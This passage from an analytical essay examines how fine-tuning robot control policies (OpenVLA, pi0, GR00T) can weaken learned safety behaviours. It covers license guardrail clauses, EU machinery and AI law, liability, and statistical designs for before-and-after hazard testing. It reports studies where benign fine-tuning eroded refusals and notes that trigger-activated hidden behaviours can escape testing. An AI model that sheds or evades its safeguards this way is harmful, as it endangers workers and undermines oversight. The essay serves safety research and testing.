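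Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans, among other things, attempts to get around safety filters. Fine-tuning on 300 harmless recordings is hardly such an attempt, even if it makes the robot less cautious. Google later released *Gemma 4* (2026) under Apache 2.0, so a VLA built on it would inherit no use restrictions from its backbone.

Ai2 released the first MolmoAct under Apache 2.0. MolmoAct2 probably has the same license, but an integrator should confirm this on the model card.

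NVIDIA has changed the terms for GR00T several times. *GR00T-N1.5-3B* was for non-commercial use only. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 for commercial use and listed packaging as one of its applications. The Open Model License, which NVIDIA last revised in October 2025, and the Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, are both relevant to that model. NVIDIA plans to use OpenMDW-1.1, a license for AI models, for future GR00T models, according to its publisher, the Linux Foundation (2026).

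| License | Applies to | Use restrictions on fine-tuned models | Safeguards must stay | Retesting required | What can end the license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | OpenVLA | No | No | No | No termination clause |
| Llama 2 | OpenVLA's backbone | Yes | No | No | Any breach, if Meta decides so |
| Apache 2.0 | π0 | No | No | No | A patent suit |
| Gemma terms | π0's backbone | Yes | No, but no deliberate circumvention | No | Any breach, if Google decides so |
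| Open Model License | GR00T N1.7, at least at first | Partly | Yes, or a similar replacement | No | Weakening a guardrail; a patent or copyright suit |
| Open Model Agreement | A later version of GR00T N1.7 | No | No | No | A patent or copyright suit |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Planned for future GR00T models | No | No | No | A patent or copyright suit |

The Open Model License requires the integrator's use to be consistent with a separate NVIDIA ethics document, but it allows the integrator to distribute its own fine-tuned model under different terms.

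If Google ends the agreement over a breach, the firm must delete every copy of the model, including fine-tuned ones. That is a serious penalty for a company with robots already at work, but losing a safety behavior by accident doesn't breach the terms.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA's Open Model License is the only one in the table that could make an integrator responsible for safety behavior lost in fine-tuning. Under a version from April 2025, anyone who bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a model's safety guardrail automatically lost all rights to the model. By October, NVIDIA had added an exception for users who replaced the guardrail with "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

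Suppose GR00T had learned to decline hazardous instructions, and training on the packing firm's recordings of sealed bleach weakened that tendency. The clause doesn't mention intent, and its definition of the model includes the learned weights. On a literal reading, the firm would have reduced the efficacy of a guardrail and, without anyone noticing, lost its license when training finished.

A court might well read the clause more narrowly. The license lists safety guardrails alongside encryption, authentication and other technical mechanisms, which suggests that it covers separate components that can be switched off rather than a tendency spread across billions of weights. It is also unclear what would count as a similar replacement. A planner that screens instructions before they reach the VLA might qualify for openly dangerous requests, but it would not restore a policy's lost tendency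 to slow down near people.

The clause is meant to protect safeguards, but it could also discourage firms from testing whether they still work after fine-tuning. The license doesn't require the firm to test its fine-tuned model. If the firm tests anyway and finds that a safeguard has been lost, it learns that it may have no right to use the model until it adds a replacement, while a firm that never tests can keep using its model in good faith.

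Whether the guardrail clause still applies depends on which copy of GR00T the integrator has. On Hugging Face, the user hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the model card for GR00T N1.7 named the Open Model License, while the GitHub page described the model as available under Apache 2.0. One user's fine-tuned version, *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, also passes the Open Model License on to anyone who downloads it. But in July NVIDIA put its own fine-tuned version, *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), under the newer Agreement, which has no guardrail clause or use policy.

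An integrator may thus find the clause in the license for one copy of GR00T N1.7 but not another. Licensing confusion also arose earlier, in *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, where a developer adapting GR00T to industrial robots asked NVIDIA what uses the weights' license allowed, because the code had a different license. An integrator would do well to save the license text when it downloads a model.

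The clause will probably not return with NVIDIA's next model, GR00T 2. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced it in November as an open model that averages a 95% success rate on new tasks after five demonstrations of each. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that NVIDIA planned to publish the weights in December but had not yet named the license. OpenMDW-1.1 is the obvious candidate because NVIDIA already had 19 models under it in August, including some from Cosmos, the family on which it built GR00T 2 (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*).

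### Who bears the risk of not testing

None of these licenses requires an integrator to retest a model after fine-tuning. NVIDIA states in the model card for its July version that putting a fine-tuned model into a larger system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". But this is guidance, and skipping the tests would not end the license.

The same card shows how easily such advice can leave out hazards. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on 402 demonstrations of a humanoid robot moving an apple to a plate, a dataset not much larger than the packing firm's, and evaluated it on more episodes of the same task. An integrator who followed that example would learn whether the robot can move apples, but not how it behaves when a person's hand is on the plate.

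The licenses do settle whether the developer or the integrator pays if something goes wrong. All of them supply the model "as is". OpenMDW-1.1 makes users solely responsible for any investigation of the model but does not require them to test it. Both NVIDIA licenses also require the integrator to cover claims that third parties bring against NVIDIA over the integrator's use of the model. If the packing robot injured a customer's employee and the employee sued NVIDIA, the packing firm would have to cover that claim too, as far as the law allows. This gives the firm a financial reason to test, though a small company may not read that far into a license for free software.

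### What restricted access makes possible

A license takes effect after the developer has handed over the weights, so a developer that keeps control of them has more options. Google DeepMind opened its first On-Device robot model to a group of trusted testers in 2025, and now gives the vision-language-action models in Gemini Robotics 2 only to selected partners. Its software kit for testers includes tools for uploading recordings, fine-tuning a model on them and downloading the result.

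When fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, the developer can review the recordings before training. This would catch data that teaches something plainly dangerous, but it would do much less to prevent the loss of safety behavior from benign fine-tuning, because benign data contains nothing to flag. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on everyday instructions through OpenAI's own service, and the model's refusals weakened.

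Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data looks more useful. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning could add its own refusal demonstrations to every customer's run without publishing them. The packing firm would upload its 300 recordings and get back a policy trained on those and, say, 100 refusals the firm never saw. No developer of robot models appears to have described doing this.

The developer could also test each fine-tuned policy in matching hazardous and harmless scenes, compare it with the original, and withhold it if the ratio of hazardous to safe completions had risen. A license can at most require the integrator to run such a test, and the integrator may lack both the scenes and the skill. But the developer would normally run the test in simulation or on its own robots, so somebody would still have to repeat part of it on the arm at the packing station.

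A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw access from a customer whose robot proves dangerous, or replace a faulty version for everyone at once. With On-Device 2, which runs on the robot's own computer, this works only if the software regularly checks whether it is still allowed to run. The Gemma terms reserve Google's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google can't reach a file on a computer with no internet connection. Cutting off access in the middle of a task could also be dangerous.

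Restricted access gives Google DeepMind these options, but the company's published documents don't describe any check on the policies that testers have fine-tuned.

### Arguments over stricter terms

The main practical objection to a safeguard clause is that nobody could enforce it. If a fine-tuned chatbot runs on a public website, its original developer can read its answers, but the developer of a robot policy used in a private warehouse would probably learn of a lost safety behavior only after an accident. The developer would then have to prove that the released model had the behavior, which requires test results for that model in scenes like those at the integrator's site. The developers of OpenVLA, π0 and MolmoAct2 report no such results.

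A license clause that is hard to enforce can still change what careful companies do. Large customers have lawyers who read licenses, and a clause that required a hazard test would give engineers a reason to ask for time to run one. This seems a fair argument for a clear, modest requirement. It is weaker for the clause NVIDIA dropped, because an engineer could not tell from the text whether ordinary fine-tuning violated it.

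Integrators can also avoid a strict license by choosing another model. In November, Runway published the weights and fine-tuning code of a 27-billion-parameter robot model under Apache 2.0. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model succeeded in 46.2% of runs on a benchmark where π0.5 succeeded in 28.0%. Strict terms on a weaker model would mostly send customers to a stronger one with a permissive license.

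Supporters of open release also object to restrictions on principle. The Linux Foundation presents OpenMDW as an alternative to custom licenses that limit use. Dolan submitted it for approval under the Open Source Definition, which prohibits licenses from excluding particular fields of use. Runway argues that hardware makers must be able to run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms.

Being able to inspect a model's internals matters a good deal for safety research. Chen and colleagues could show how hazardous completions rise during fine-tuning because they had the weights of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and Karne and Balaji could not have probed a policy's activations through a hosted service. A guardrail clause without a research exception could even prohibit safety studies, since the obvious way to measure how fine-tuning weakens refusals is to fine-tune a model in a way that weakens them.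 Hosted fine-tuning still allows some of this research. Qi and colleagues could compare GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers before and after training, but could not inspect its internals to see what had changed.

Restricting access to model weights could both hurt and help small firms. Physical Intelligence released π0 so that anyone could experiment with fine-tuning it on their own robots, and a three-person integrator can start the same day. A tester program may turn that firm down, and a hosted service would require it to send recordings from inside a customer's building to another company. But small firms are also the least able to build a simulator, film refusals and run a few hundred hazardous trials, so they would gain the most if a developer did that work for every customer. A sensible compromise would be to publish the weights and offer the tests and refusal data with them, so that firms could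 use them without needing permission.

A duty to preserve safeguards has no effect if the model was released without any, as OpenVLA, π0 and MolmoAct2 probably were. An integrator whose robot hands a knife to a baby would still comply if the model would have done the same at release. Such a clause could even reward a developer for doing no safety training, because customers could then fine-tune the model without breaching the clause.

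A duty to test the finished robot would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the original model could do. The integrator would have to run paired tests with hazards from its own site and give its customer the results. For the packing firm, the tests would require a leaking bottle, an intact one and a few days of trials.

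## Who is responsible for checking, and what a check can show

Suppose the packing firm fine-tunes π0 for a customer's warehouse in the European Union. The developer of the policy, the maker of the arm, the packing firm and the customer could each check whether the result is safe. The law leaves most of this checking to the packing firm as integrator, but doesn't require it to compare the policy's behavior before and after fine-tuning. The EU's specific rules for AI in machines are not due until 2028.

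### The integrator as manufacturer

An integrator sets up an industrial arm for a particular job by adding a gripper, a policy and a workspace. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international safety standard for complete industrial robot installations, mainly sets duties for integrators. They must identify the hazards of the finished installation, reduce the risks, confirm that the protective measures work and tell the operator how to use the robot safely. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

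Under EU law, a company that assembles a robot station and sells it under its own name is normally the station's manufacturer and must assess its risks before selling it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will govern this from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Industry representatives asked to delay some requirements for control systems until December 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, but the EU's amendments of July 2026 did not change the starting date.

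One new requirement is that a machine with "self-evolving" behavior must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot that turns on a stove when told to put a rack in it would break this rule. It is less clear whether a policy counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after installation.

### When fine-tuning makes someone else responsible

A customer might fine-tune the policy for new products after the station has run for a year. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. New weights can count, because the regulation covers changes by "physical or digital means", wording kept from the original proposal (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new rules to require people who modify machinery to assess the risk.

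The final definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan for and that create a hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

If fine-tuning removes a policy's trained behavior of slowing down near people, the customer's duties depend on the other safeguards. Where a fence and a speed limiter already control the risk, the customer needs no new guard and does not become the manufacturer. Where the risk assessment relied on the policy to slow down, the customer would probably have to add protection and take over the manufacturer's duties. The customer has to notice that the behavior is gone before it can tell which case applies.

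Relying on a policy's caution for safety may also trigger an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires one for six categories of machinery, including safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behavior. A firm that advertises π0's refusals as protection for workers may fall into this category, but it may avoid it by selling the policy as packing software. Integrators therefore have a reason to base their safety case on conventional safeguards, which is sensible engineering but may leave nobody obliged to check the refusals.

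### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

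| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | New product liability rules, for products sold or put into service after this date |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in some regulated products; AI requirements for machinery |

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI-specific rules. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, since a station that crushes a hand is still unlawful, but for now no AI-specific rule covers how its maker manages training data or monitors the model after sale.

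The gap may not close completely in 2028. The Omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission has to carry over, including those on risk management, accuracy, monitoring and incident reports. The list leaves out the article on who becomes responsible after a modification. That article also requires the original provider to give the modifier technical information, and the Omnibus introduced fines for not doing so. For a packing robot, responsibility will probably depend on the narrower definition in the Machinery Regulation.

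The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, but a policy that outputs only movements is probably not one. Even if it were, someone who modified it would become the new provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If that amount is unknown, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. Fully fine-tuning OpenVLA on eight GPUs for 15 hours takes at most about $1.4\times10^{20}$ operations, less than 1/200 of that limit.

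### Who pays for an injury

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The packing firm is liable as the station's manufacturer even if the defect was already in the downloaded policy. A customer who substantially modifies the station and supplies it to someone else can become liable in the same way.

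The developer of an open policy is harder to hold liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its rules, a company that builds such software into its product can't pass liability back to the developer. It is debatable whether a robotics company that gives away weights to attract customers is acting commercially.

Test results matter in such a case because a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A firm that has never tested its robot with a hazard present would have little evidence to offer in its defense.

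The United States has no close equivalent to the Machinery Regulation. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards, but the workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specific to robots. The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary, although a court or inspector may use it to judge what a careful firm would have done. Injured workers usually can't sue their employer because workers' compensation replaces lawsuits. State law does let them sue the companies that supplied the machine, so the packing firm has a financial reason to test in the United States too.

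### What developers and operators can contribute

Developers could save every integrator work by publishing test scenes and refusal data, along with the released policy's results on robots it can already control. But a developer can't test for a customer who sends bleach and baby food through the same station, or for a camera the integrator mounted too low to show a leak.

Microsoft and NVIDIA place some responsibility on integrators in their joint guidance on open-weight models, announced in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the companies warn that organizations running open models may have to supply controls that the provider of a hosted model would handle, and that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections without affecting its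 performance. The law firm Cooley reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026).

This division of labor suits NVIDIA because it releases open models. The reasoning still applies to robots, because only the integrator has the finished combination of weights, arm and site. The guidance offers limited help with a packing station. Its five risk categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias, and none is specifically about a machine injuring someone. In December, NVIDIA followed the guidance with a set of tools called Model Risk Bench. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes a cycle of testing a model, training it further and testing it again, but mentions no tests with robots.

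The operator controls what happens after delivery, including which products share a station, who works beside the arm, and whether staff disable a stop that interrupts them too often. The operator will also be the first to see a near miss. But the operator can't reasonably be expected to discover that fine-tuning on 300 recordings changed how a neural network responds to bleach, unless the integrator explains what to look for.

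Researchers who studied robots controlled by language models have called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm (described in Lindahl, 2025). Certifying a downloaded policy would be of limited use because fine-tuning changes the policy. Certification would have to cover the finished station, and a three-person firm might struggle to pay for that after every retraining.

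The integrator should therefore run the final check. The developer should supply scenes and data for it, and the operator should supply a list of products and working practices.

### Why safety depends on the setting

A packing station could still be unsafe even if the developer gave the policy excellent refusals and the integrator preserved them perfectly. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need safeguards that take account of context. According to GRASP Lab, this is because a chatbot can usually treat a request for bomb-building instructions as dangerous everywhere, while a robot has to notice when its surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous. For example, a request to pour hot water is fine if the water goes into a mug, but not if it would land on someone's hand.

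The right behavior can also differ between robots. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) gives the example of a delivery robot that should stay out of construction sites, a restriction that may not suit a robot helping disaster victims. Similarly, a refusal learned in the developer's settings may be wrong at the integrator's site. For example, a policy trained to avoid every wet bottle would be useless at a station that packs goods from a cold store, where condensation is normal.

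Robey and colleagues propose written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes information about safety. Written rules would need a planner to apply them, because policies like OpenVLA and π0 often ignore parts of their instructions. Checks outside the policy are the most useful of the three against losses from fine-tuning, because retraining the policy doesn't change how they work. A moisture sensor under the bottles, for example, works the same after retraining.

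These safeguards have limits too. A light curtain stops the arm when a hand comes in, but it can't distinguish bleach from detergent. A second AI model monitoring the scene might, but it would make its own mistakes and need testing. Sinha and colleagues warn that separate layers can together produce unsafe behavior that none would produce alone, for instance because their timing doesn't match. If a monitor takes two seconds to recognize a leak, the arm may already have put the bottle in the box.

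### A check before and after fine-tuning

The packing firm can build its test from the hazards in its risk assessment. It might prepare 100 hazardous scenes, varying the products, positions, lighting and type of hazard, and pair each with a similar but harmless scene. Colored water can replace bleach, and a dummy hand with a force sensor can replace a colleague's hand. The firm then runs both the original policy and the fine-tuned one in every scene, using the arm, gripper, cameras and controller that the customer will receive. It should decide in advance what counts as a failure, and score attempts and near misses as well as completed harmful actions.

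A similar design already exists for language models. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) tested one of NVIDIA's open models with 260 requests to judge people by traits such as religion, each paired with a lawful version of the same task. After safety training, the model declined 59% of the improper requests, up from 8%, and still completed 99.8% of the lawful ones. It also declined 54% of the improper requests in two areas absent from the training data. The packing firm should likewise keep some hazards out of training and use them only for testing.

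If the original policy can't do the harmless tasks on the firm's arm, it can't serve as a baseline, and the firm has to rely on the developer's results or on the fine-tuned policy's results alone. The comparison becomes easier at the next retraining, because the firm can use the version already in use as the baseline.

The firm also needs to know which file it is testing. Markovic quotes the guidance's advice to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the download matches the published original. Testing alone can easily miss a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. The firm should also record a digital fingerprint of the final weights and of the file that converts outputs into movements, since installing a different version of either could invalidate the test.

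### Detecting a change

Suppose each policy attempts all 100 hazardous scenes once. The informative scenes are those where the outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number in which the original policy was safe and the new one was not, and $c$ the number in which the reverse happened. If fine-tuning made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of $c$ or fewer improvements would be

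$$p=\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}$$

With 12 scenes that became unsafe and 2 that became safe, $p$ is $(1+14+91)/16{,}384$, or about 0.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If no scenes became safe, at least five would have to become unsafe for $p$ to fall below 5%.

To distinguish caution from lack of skill, the firm should count only scenes in which the original policy completed the harmless twin. One run of each twin gives only a rough measure of skill, so a few repeats would help.

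Comparing the policy before and after fine-tuning can reveal a large loss of safety behavior in a day or two of testing. It would probably miss a policy that became unsafe in 3 of 100 scenes. It also doesn't show whether the robot is safe enough to install, because a policy that was equally dangerous both times would show no change.

### Showing that failures are rare

For the decision to install, the firm needs a limit on how often the fine-tuned robot fails when it meets a hazard. If the true failure rate is $q$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

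$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The table assumes three minutes per run, including the time to reset the scene, and a station that meets one leaking bottle a day.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Testing time | A robot at that rate packs a leaking bottle about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 hours | 11 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 hours | 34 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 hours | 100 days |
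| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 hours | 11 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours | 2.7 years |

A robot could therefore pass all 100 runs and still pack more than ten leaking bottles a year. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the firm needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, which takes almost four weeks of testing on eight-hour weekdays. If one run fails, the firm needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

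These figures assume that each run is an independent sample of the hazards at the site. Suppose the firm tests ten scenes ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scene. The 100 runs then provide only as much information as ten, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Testing new bottles, leaks and camera conditions adds more information than repeating the same scene, but the tests still won't cover hazards that the firm didn't think of.

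A firm can also get a misleading result by testing several versions of a policy and installing whichever passes. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If the firm tests ten equally unsafe versions, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes. The firm should choose a version using one set of scenes and run the final test on another.

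### Combining the policy with an outside safeguard

Adding a separate safeguard can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the policy packs 3% of leaking bottles and a moisture sensor misses 5% of leaks. If the two fail independently, 0.15% of leaking bottles get through. Confirming that rate by testing the whole station takes about 2,000 runs without a failure, while testing the two parts separately takes only 99 such runs for the policy and 59 for the sensor, though with somewhat less confidence in the combined result.

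The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the policy and the safeguard fail independently. If the safeguard is a second model that uses the same camera, both may miss a clear liquid, and the combined rate could be as high as 3%. A sensor that detects moisture directly is less likely to fail in the same cases as the policy. The firm should still run some tests with both in place, focusing on leaks that are hard to see.

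Successful test runs can't show that a policy is reliable enough to replace a certified emergency stop. Many safety controls on industrial machines have to meet a level called PL d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by observation alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the components and the design of the circuit, and nobody has a comparable calculation for a policy with billions of learned weights. The force, speed and stopping limits that protect people should therefore stay outside the policy.

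For hazards that depend on context, such as bleach on baby food, testing may be the best evidence available. Sinha and colleagues recommend combining many simulated tests with fewer on real hardware, grading failures by severity, and continuing to evaluate the robot after it enters service. The packing firm could send a few harmless dummy leaks through the station every week and repeat the full comparison whenever it retrains the policy. Ten dummy leaks a week would add about 500 runs a year under the station's actual lighting and with its actual products.
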